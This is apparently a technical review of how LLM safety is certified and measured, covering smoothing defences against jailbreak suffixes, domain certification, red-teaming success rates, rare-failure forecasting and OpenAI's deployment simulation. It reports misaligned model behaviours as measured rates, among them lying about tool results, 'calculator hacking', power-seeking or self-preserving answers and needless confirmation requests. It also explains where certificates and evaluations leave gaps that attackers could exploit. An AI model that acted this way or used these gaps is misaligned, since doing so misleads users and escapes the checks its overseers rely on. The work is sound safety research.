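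Those figures rely on a curve fitted to the average over many attack suffixes, but the definition concerns a single suffix. If 5% of suffixes survived every change and the other 95% survived none, the curve would still show 5%, but the vote would never stop the surviving suffixes, however many copies the defence made. To justify the higher figures, a developer needs the success rate of each suffix as well as the average.

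The type of random change also matters. For consecutive blocks, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted the curve $0.165e^{-0.112k}+0.043$, which does not fall to 5% until $k=28$. Changing the same number of characters in a 24-character block is therefore not enough to meet the same tolerance. Both curves level off above zero, so if the fits are right, no value of $k$ satisfies the original assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models.

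Chen and colleagues avoid assumptions about the attack and certify every substitution of up to $d$ tokens. Their certificates apply to a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. In one version, the defence hides each token behind a mask with probability $\beta$ and takes the share $p$ of noisy copies that the detector flags. If an attacker substitutes $d$ tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability $\beta^d$, and the attack then has no effect. The share of flagged copies after the attack is therefore at least

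$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $p$ close to 1, this guarantees that at least 10% of copies are flagged as harmful after one substitution, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A detector that required half the copies to be flagged would get no certificate. Chen and colleagues instead set the threshold at 0.0046%, so one flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough to block a prompt. They chose this value by testing harmless prompts but did not estimate the false-alarm rate on independent data.

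Chen and colleagues certified 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement tokens. With the smaller Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.82 and 1.54. Even if the detector flagged every copy, the masking formula would give a radius of only four tokens. When they raised the threshold to 10% in a subset of their tests, the average radius fell to zero.

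A radius of two tokens is small, but it is close to the largest desirable radius for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an editor can change before a request may stop being harmful, and the average was 2.12. A detector certified beyond that radius would have to flag some harmless prompts, much as the certified digit classifier kept labels that no longer fitted the image. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius with random replacement reached only 6.6.

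A larger radius can also be meaningless. In another test, the defence left the first ten tokens of each prompt unchanged and added noise to the rest. If the noise replaces every later token, the detector's decision depends only on those ten tokens and the certified radius is infinite, even though a short addition could change the request. The certificates also don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, or an assistant's answers after a prompt passes the detector.

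Noise also makes harmless prompts harder to read. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide tokens only in the user's text and train Llama-3 to handle the gaps. They report 94.1% utility on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for character-level noise. In their tests, the success rate of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this does not bound the success rate over all edits.

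### A written distribution of prompts

A tester can write down a distribution of prompts and bound the failure rate on it, instead of looking for the worst edit. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The user stores the parts of possible scenarios in a graph. In a test of long conversations, for example, each node holds a question and each edge joins two questions with related meanings, so a random path through the graph makes a coherent conversation. The program assigns weights to the options, draws a part of the graph at random and inserts its text into a template. Other tools can turn the result into an image.

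The draws are independent, so the certificate is a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that the model behaves as required on a prompt drawn from the program's distribution.

In a driving test, the program generated scenes of a vehicle turning right in the rain. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, had at least a 90% chance of giving an incorrect and unsafe response. To test privacy, Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER, which bounds the probability of a forbidden output for each prompt without relying on a sampled answer. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution of prompts.

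Both results are lower bounds on failure, so they show that the models have a problem on these prompts. How often the problem would occur in use depends on the probability weights. Suppose a driving model fails in 90% of rainy scenes and 10% of dry ones. A program that draws rain half the time gives a failure rate of 50%, and one that draws it a tenth of the time gives 18%. Lumos makes the weights explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them, but the programmer still has to choose them.

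Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest attainable for real deployments, because some failures are inevitable in such a large space of inputs. The two-token radius gives their argument some support, since the worst-case proof covers so few rewordings. But an attacker doesn't draw prompts from the tester's program. A failure that the program generates once in a million draws barely affects the certified rate, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

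### One prompt, many answers

Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt $x$ and bound its elicitation probability $p$, here the chance that a sampled answer is harmful. Ordinary sampling gives an upper bound on $p$, but if no harmful answer turns up, the lower bound is zero. Their new method produces a positive lower bound by searching for harmful answers and adding up their probabilities, since the total can never exceed $p$. Each answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which the software can read from the model. The search uses patterns in the model's activations to decide where to look. If those patterns are a poor guide, the bound is weaker but still correct.

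Nazeri and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about a dozen answers in the test with the longest answers. Sampling found no harmful answers and gave upper bounds on their probability between about 4% and 28%. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, the search proved a lower bound of about $2\times10^{-14}$ and sampling gave an upper bound of 26%, so the true probability could lie anywhere between the two.

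A positive lower bound shows that a harmful answer is possible, so it can refute a claim of perfect safety but cannot certify that a model is safe. Certification needs the upper bound, which takes more samples. A tester using this method would need about 3,700 answers without a leak to show that one prompt leaks an address less than once in 1,000 answers. The result also depends on how the tester defines harm. Several of these experiments classed an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned a listed word would count as harmful.

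### Every prompt, through a model of permitted answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a bound that holds for any prompt, including one that an attacker has optimised. They use a second language model, the guide $G$, which they train only on text from the permitted subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt. The main model $L$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, and the system accepts it only if

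$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{cN}\,G(y),$$

where $c$ is a threshold that the developer sets. If the answer fails the check, the system tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost directly. If $y$ fails the check for a given prompt, the system can't return it. If it passes, each attempt produces it with probability $L(y\mid x)$, which is at most $2^{cN}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the complete system $M$ therefore satisfies

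$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,2^{cN}\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise the bound by rewording the prompt. The distribution in this certificate is $G$, which is over answers. In the medical version, Emde and colleagues trained the guide on PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and answers, and on the main model's responses to its questions. The certificate is strict for answers that are improbable under $G$ and loose for answers that resemble the guide's training text. If the training text for an email assistant contained private addresses, the guide could give them a high probability, and the bound would offer little protection.

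The main model in the medical test was Llama-3-8B. Emde and colleagues used answers to non-medical questions as the forbidden set and chose the threshold so that every answer in it had a bound of at most $10^{-5}$. At that threshold, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers, and its score on PubMedQA fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. Tightening the bound to $10^{-10}$ reduced the score to 47.7%.

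These bounds apply to each forbidden answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service handling ten requests a second should aim for a bound of about $10^{-9}$ if it can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That works for one specific answer, but a set of 1,000 forbidden answers could have a combined probability 1,000 times as high. If an assistant has 1,000 private addresses and each could appear in only 100 different answers, a bound of $10^{-5}$ on each of these 100,000 answers gives a combined bound of 1, which rules out nothing. The developer also can't list every forbidden answer, so the check covers only a sample of them.

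The guide also evaluates an answer without its question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often to file tax returns. The system might also accept that answer to a question about how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the question's subject in its answer.

### Typos, reformatting and future prompts

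Many prompt changes come from ordinary users and software. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied changes in layout, keyboard typos, added markup and invisible characters, but not paraphrases. They certify classification tasks in which the model's first token gives the answer. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the certificate states that

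$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\text{the model still answers }y\text{ on }x+\delta\big]\ge 1-\phi,$$

where $\delta$ is the change that a random edit makes to the model's internal numbers and $r$ is its distribution. Their experiments used $\phi=0.1$.

Nobody knows $r$ exactly, so the proof starts from a uniform distribution $u$ over a box of possible changes. It then assumes that the real distribution is not too concentrated in any part of the box and rarely falls outside it. For any event $A$, such as a wrong answer, this gives

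$$\mathbb{P}_r(A)\le K\,\mathbb{P}_u(A)+\epsilon.$$

The constant $K$ limits the concentration, and $\epsilon$ is the largest probability allowed outside the box. If the failure rate under uniform changes is 1% and $\epsilon=1\%$, the bound on the real failure rate is 6% with $K=5$ and 51% with $K=50$. Zhou and colleagues estimated the edges of the box from half of their altered prompts and tested the certificates on the other half. A developer whose users make different mistakes would need new estimates.

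They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, on tasks that each model did well on until the prompts changed. Without any correction, they could certify between 8% and 32% of examples, depending on the model and the kind of change. Subtracting the average shift that the changes cause in the model's output scores raised the range to between 14% and 64%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts. The models almost always classified altered versions of certified examples correctly, so the certificates seem conservative for the changes tested.

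Zhou and colleagues extend the result to new examples by assuming that they come from the same distribution as a calibration set and by subtracting an allowance for sampling error. For Qwen-3-8B with typos and similar changes, they certified 64% of examples after the correction, but the guaranteed accuracy on new altered examples was 43%.

Calibration data also support a certificate for a guardrail, a separate model that checks an assistant's output. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) describe a system that checks an answer claim by claim and generates a claim again if the guardrail considers it risky. They define risk as 1 minus the guardrail's score for "safe". If the average risk on $n$ calibration prompts is $\hat R$, one form of their upper bound is the value $b>\hat R$ that solves

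$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{b}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-b}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. They also calculate a binomial bound and use whichever is smaller. For an average risk of 2% on 1,000 prompts, the equation gives an upper bound of 3.3% at 95% confidence. This kind of formula bounds the average over prompts, so individual answers can be much riskier.

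Theorems of this type rely on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and future prompts could swap places without changing their joint distribution. The theorem in *C-SafeGen* doesn't state a prompt distribution, so the developer has to supply one by choosing the calibration prompts. Attackers who adapt after release would violate exchangeability. *C-SafeGen* also measures risk with the guardrail's own score, so a leaked address that the guardrail scores as safe adds almost nothing to it.

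### One privacy claim under each certificate

Suppose a company wants to certify that no prompt will make its assistant leak a private email address, where a leak is any answer that contains an address from a protected list. Domain certification is the only method here that covers every prompt, but it bounds the probability of each forbidden answer separately. The other methods either bound the total rate of leaks for a narrower range of prompts or certify a component that screens prompts or answers.

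| Certificate | What varies | What a good result would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | The defence's random changes to an attack string | Attack strings of the measured kind rarely survive the vote | New kinds of attack and ordinary requests that cause a leak |
| Smoothed detector | Every substitution of up to about two tokens in a given request | The detector still flags that request | Longer rewrites, insertions and requests that the detector already misses |
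| Lumos | Prompts drawn from a written program | The leak rate on that distribution is below a stated bound | Prompts that the program rarely or never draws |
| Fixed-prompt bound | The sampled answer | The leak rate for that prompt, at that temperature, is below a stated bound | Every other prompt |
| Domain certification | Every possible prompt | Each tested answer containing an address has a probability below a stated bound | The combined probability of all such answers, including untested ones |
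| Random typos and reformatting | Random surface changes to a request | A model that classifies requests keeps the right label on at least 90% of altered copies | Paraphrases, deliberate attacks and the assistant's own answers |
| Calibrated guardrail | Future prompts that resemble the calibration prompts | The guardrail's average risk score stays below a stated bound | Leaks that the guardrail misses and changes in how people use the assistant |

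## Adversarial evaluations and the estimation of rare failures

Developers have no certificate for most of the behaviours that worry them, so they test models by attacking them. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and the developer reports an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. This rate depends not only on the model but also on which requests were written, which versions of them a search procedure produced and how many attempts the budget allowed. These choices amount to a base distribution and a perturbation distribution, even if the developer never specifies either.

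In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, an evaluator has to state the distribution of attack goals, the conditions under which the attacker works and the criteria for success. If two studies differ in these respects, a larger sample will not make their rates comparable.

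### The number of attempts

Let $D$ be the distribution of harmful requests and $r$ the distribution of attack prompts made from each request. Let $p(x')$ be the elicitation probability of the attack prompt $x'$. If an attacker makes $K$ attempts, chosen without looking at the model's earlier answers, and needs only one of them to work, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'_1,\dots,x'_K\sim r(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-p(x'_k)\big)\Big].$$

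The number of attempts per request can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying with each of 100 requests on any attempt, while model B always complies with two of them and never with the other 98. With one attempt per request, both models are expected to comply with 2% of the requests. With 50 attempts, model A is expected to comply at least once with 64% of them, while model B's rate is still 2%.

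Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that measured success differently for two attack methods. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new method, using the best of 392 answers per request, and 31% for an established one, using a single answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 answers would be 98%.

They then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, fewer requests had a success probability of practically zero. In another test, they sampled 50 answers to each unaltered request and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although that study used a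 different judge.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling on a much larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one answer by always taking the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
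|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few answers sampled per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request. The first ranking is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the second to an attacker who can keep asking without penalty.

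### Judges, prompt sets and adaptive attackers

A program usually decides which answers count as harmful, and its mistakes affect the rate. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected rate for single answers is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. For the second system, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% would produce this result.

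False alarms matter even more when one success in many attempts is enough to count a request as answered harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. The right-hand column of the table therefore depends on a very low false-alarm rate.

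The requests in an adversarial evaluation may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. One asked for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that, among ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on such a set partly reflects a model's willingness to answer ordinary questions.

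Changing the prompts can also reverse a ranking of models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often models produced runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens. They generated prompts at random from a language model's token embeddings, so the prompt distribution depended on which model supplied the embeddings. On prompts derived from a small Qwen model, the failure probability was 1.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and 9.0% for Mistral-7B. When each model received prompts derived from its own embeddings, the failure probability was 30.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.9% for Mistral-7B.

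The two models in that second comparison faced different prompts, so it does not show which is better in general. The effect of the prompts is clearer within a single model. Qwen3.8-27B gave highly repetitive answers to 5.0% of prompts from one outside source and 0.09% from another, but between the same two sources its rate of runaway length rose only from 7.2% to 8.6%. A tester therefore could not have used a single conversion factor to correct both rates for the change of prompts. Eshra and colleagues state that a different prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, and that their figures do not estimate how often the failures occur in use.

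Defences that stop a fixed set of known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them, so the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends adaptive evaluations. An adaptive attacker chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier answers, so the perturbation distribution depends on the model under test. Two models that face the same attacker therefore receive different prompts, which makes them harder to compare.

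In a public competition analysed by CAISI and its partners, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models, and every model proved vulnerable. One success is enough to show that a model can be hijacked, but the success rate depends on the model and also on who entered, how long they persisted and which scenarios the organisers chose.

### One failure in a million queries

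A rare failure can escape a large evaluation and still be likely in use. If a model fails with probability one in a million on each query, independently, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including a failure that occurs on average once in a million queries. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day would produce one such failure a day on average. Some days would have several, and about 37% would have none. At a billion queries a day, the average would be 1,000 failures.

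By the rule of three, direct testing at this level needs about three million queries without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from far fewer queries.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of the evaluation queries. If a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests, a count of failures gives the same result whether the most dangerous request had a 1% chance of success or a one-in-a-billion chance. The elicitation probabilities distinguish these cases. The forecast works as follows:

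1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each of $m$ evaluation queries.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate $S(\psi)$, the share of all queries that would score higher. For the $i$-th highest score, this is about $i/(m+1)$.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$, to these ten points by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative.
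5. For a deployment of $n$ queries, find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}\big).$$

$Q_p(n)$ is a quantile of the elicitation probabilities, and it serves as the forecast of the highest one among $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which $\ln S$ becomes linear at high scores. They justify this choice partly by how well it fits their data, and partly by analogy with how regularly a model's average error on validation data falls with more training.

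As a simplified example, suppose the line is drawn through two points, with one query in 100 having an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 having one above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4, and every further tenfold increase on the fitted line does the same. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for 100,000. If the second point had been $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be only 0.3%. Small differences among the top few queries can have a large effect on the forecast.

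Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using 100,000 queries written by a language model for each of 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all evaluation and deployment sizes, 72% were. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

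The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence, so it is somewhat reassuring that the first method tended to overestimate.

Jones and colleagues ran two other tests with more realistic measures or less hostile queries. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. When a query with an elicitation probability above 50% appeared only in the deployment set, the forecast predicted it 75% of the time. They also varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error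 of these forecasts was 0.05 in probability.

These forecasts all rely on Jones and colleagues' assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They ensured this in their experiments by splitting one collection of generated queries into evaluation and deployment sets. The 86% therefore measures how well the method extrapolates to more queries of the same kind. It does not cover attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model, and Jones and colleagues leave both to later work.

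### Kinds of query that the evaluation misses

The forecast can fail even when the two distributions are the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits its error into three parts. Chance variation among the top evaluation scores usually pushes the forecast too high. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If a rare, high-risk kind of query is missing from the evaluation sample but present in deployment, the forecast tends to be too low.

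Suppose that one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind that succeeds half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of containing one, while a deployment of a million would contain about ten. The worst query in deployment would then succeed at least half the time, but the fitted line reflects only the other queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underpredicted the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one test, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had generated the queries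 for each substance from a single instruction, which may have made them more alike than real prompts and easier to extrapolate from.

The problem is worse when the evaluation and deployment distributions differ, even slightly. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures of distance and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. In the example above, removing the dangerous kind of query from the evaluation distribution would change only one query in 100,000. A developer who compared typical queries from the two distributions would probably not notice the difference.

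They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords outside the training set. But training can also improve the forecast by making the model worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks updates that would directly raise a risk score, and in the same game it greatly reduced the highest leak probability.

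### Reweighting answers from another model

Angell and colleagues hold the query fixed and estimate its elicitation probability from sampled answers. They use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. It draws answers from a second model, which produces harmful answers more often than the target model, and then corrects for the difference.

Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the target model gives answer $y$ to query $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the second model does. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

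$$p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)\right].$$

With $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ from the second model, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i).$$

An answer that the second model produces 1,000 times as often as the target gets a weight of 1/1,000. For example, suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the second model gives a harmful answer half the time. Five hundred samples from the target would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. Five hundred from the second model would contain about 250 harmful answers, with an average weight of 0.0002, and the estimate would be close to the correct 0.0001.

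The estimate is correct on average if the second model can produce every harmful answer that the target can, but a single run can still be badly wrong. If half of the target's harmful probability lies in answers that the second model almost never gives, most runs will miss them and estimate about half the true risk. A rare run that includes one will give it a very large weight and greatly overestimate the risk. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the second model to keep the variation between runs small. Their method requires access to the target's weights, which limits its use by outside testers.

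They report that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. They compared against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and left out queries for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the method is for probabilities far below $10^{-4}$. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling in practice.

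### Queries and outputs

Jones and colleagues measure the risk of some queries and extrapolate to forecast the risk of the worst query in a larger set. Angell and colleagues reweight outputs, which improves the estimate for a query the tester already has but gives no information about other queries.

That second limitation matters because small changes in wording have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Some rewordings changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. In a check on 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to each original and to its riskiest rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals and 61% of the riskiest rewordings produced a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect than the riskiest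 of 25, but an attacker can choose the riskiest.

The two methods can work together. Importance sampling could supply the elicitation probabilities that the forecast needs, in place of the probability of one specific sentence. Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction by using 30% of their rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

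$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were accurate, but both groups of queries came from the same 309 requests. The predictions also used an $F$ taken directly from the evaluation queries, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest observed risk, however large $n$ is. Estimating probabilities above that risk requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line. Neither method supplies the distribution of queries, which developers can try to obtain by sampling real usage.

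When a tester can write down the query distribution, a program can search it for rare failures and still estimate their probability. Eshra and colleagues do this in stages. They run 1,000 random prompts, keep the 100 that produce the longest answers, and generate variations that produce answers at least as long. Each stage covers about a tenth of the probability of the one before. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the third stage cross the failure threshold, the estimated failure probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.2$, or 0.2%.

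Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 queries to estimate a 0.03% probability of runaway answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the estimate is for the model and filter combined. They checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases with open models, and they do not claim it is accurate for failures much rarer than the ones in those cases.

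Even with a fixed query distribution, the best estimator depends on which errors the tester most wants to avoid. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating output probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ in small language models. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their new staged method beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and roughly matched it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. They suggest that the method that overestimates may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks, even though it will raise more false alarms.

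## Replaying real usage to predict behaviour after release

OpenAI has a large sample of what people ask ChatGPT, and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It replays old conversations with the new model and uses the rate of misbehaviour in the replies as the forecast. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

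### The five steps

Let $Y$ be the model in use and $X$ the candidate to replace it.

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with $Y$. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
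4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, have a language model grade the replies, and record the share that show it.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with $X$ and compare the rates.

Write $r_c(X\to Y)$ for the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when $X$ answers prefixes from $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ for the rate once $X$ is in real use. The forecast is

$$r_c(X)\approx r_c(X\to Y).$$

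The base distribution is the set of conversations people had with the old model, $Y$, and the tester replaces one reply in each with a reply from the new model, $X$. The earlier replies in a prefix are off-policy because $Y$ wrote them, and $X$'s replies might have led to a different conversation. The method also generates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how users would respond to $X$. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

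### Four launches and twenty behaviours

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts apply mainly to consumer chat.

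For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 behaviours. Some were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for earlier launches were retrospective.

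They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers only disallowed content. For the other, they assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### The direction and size of changes

A developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for seven (54%). With misaligned actions included, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

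The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to Williams and colleagues counting ties as wrong. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content, where those prompts showed no difference between one model and the next. Without those three cases, the scores would be nine out of ten and seven out of ten.

The other misses show that challenging prompts can mislead. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. Prompts that an older model failed on are not a random sample of requests, so a new model can do worse on them while doing better overall.

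For the size of each rate, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. The median of this ratio was 1.5 over all the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The range was wide, as these GPT-5.4 results show (all per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
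|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The 21-fold miss in the last row is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

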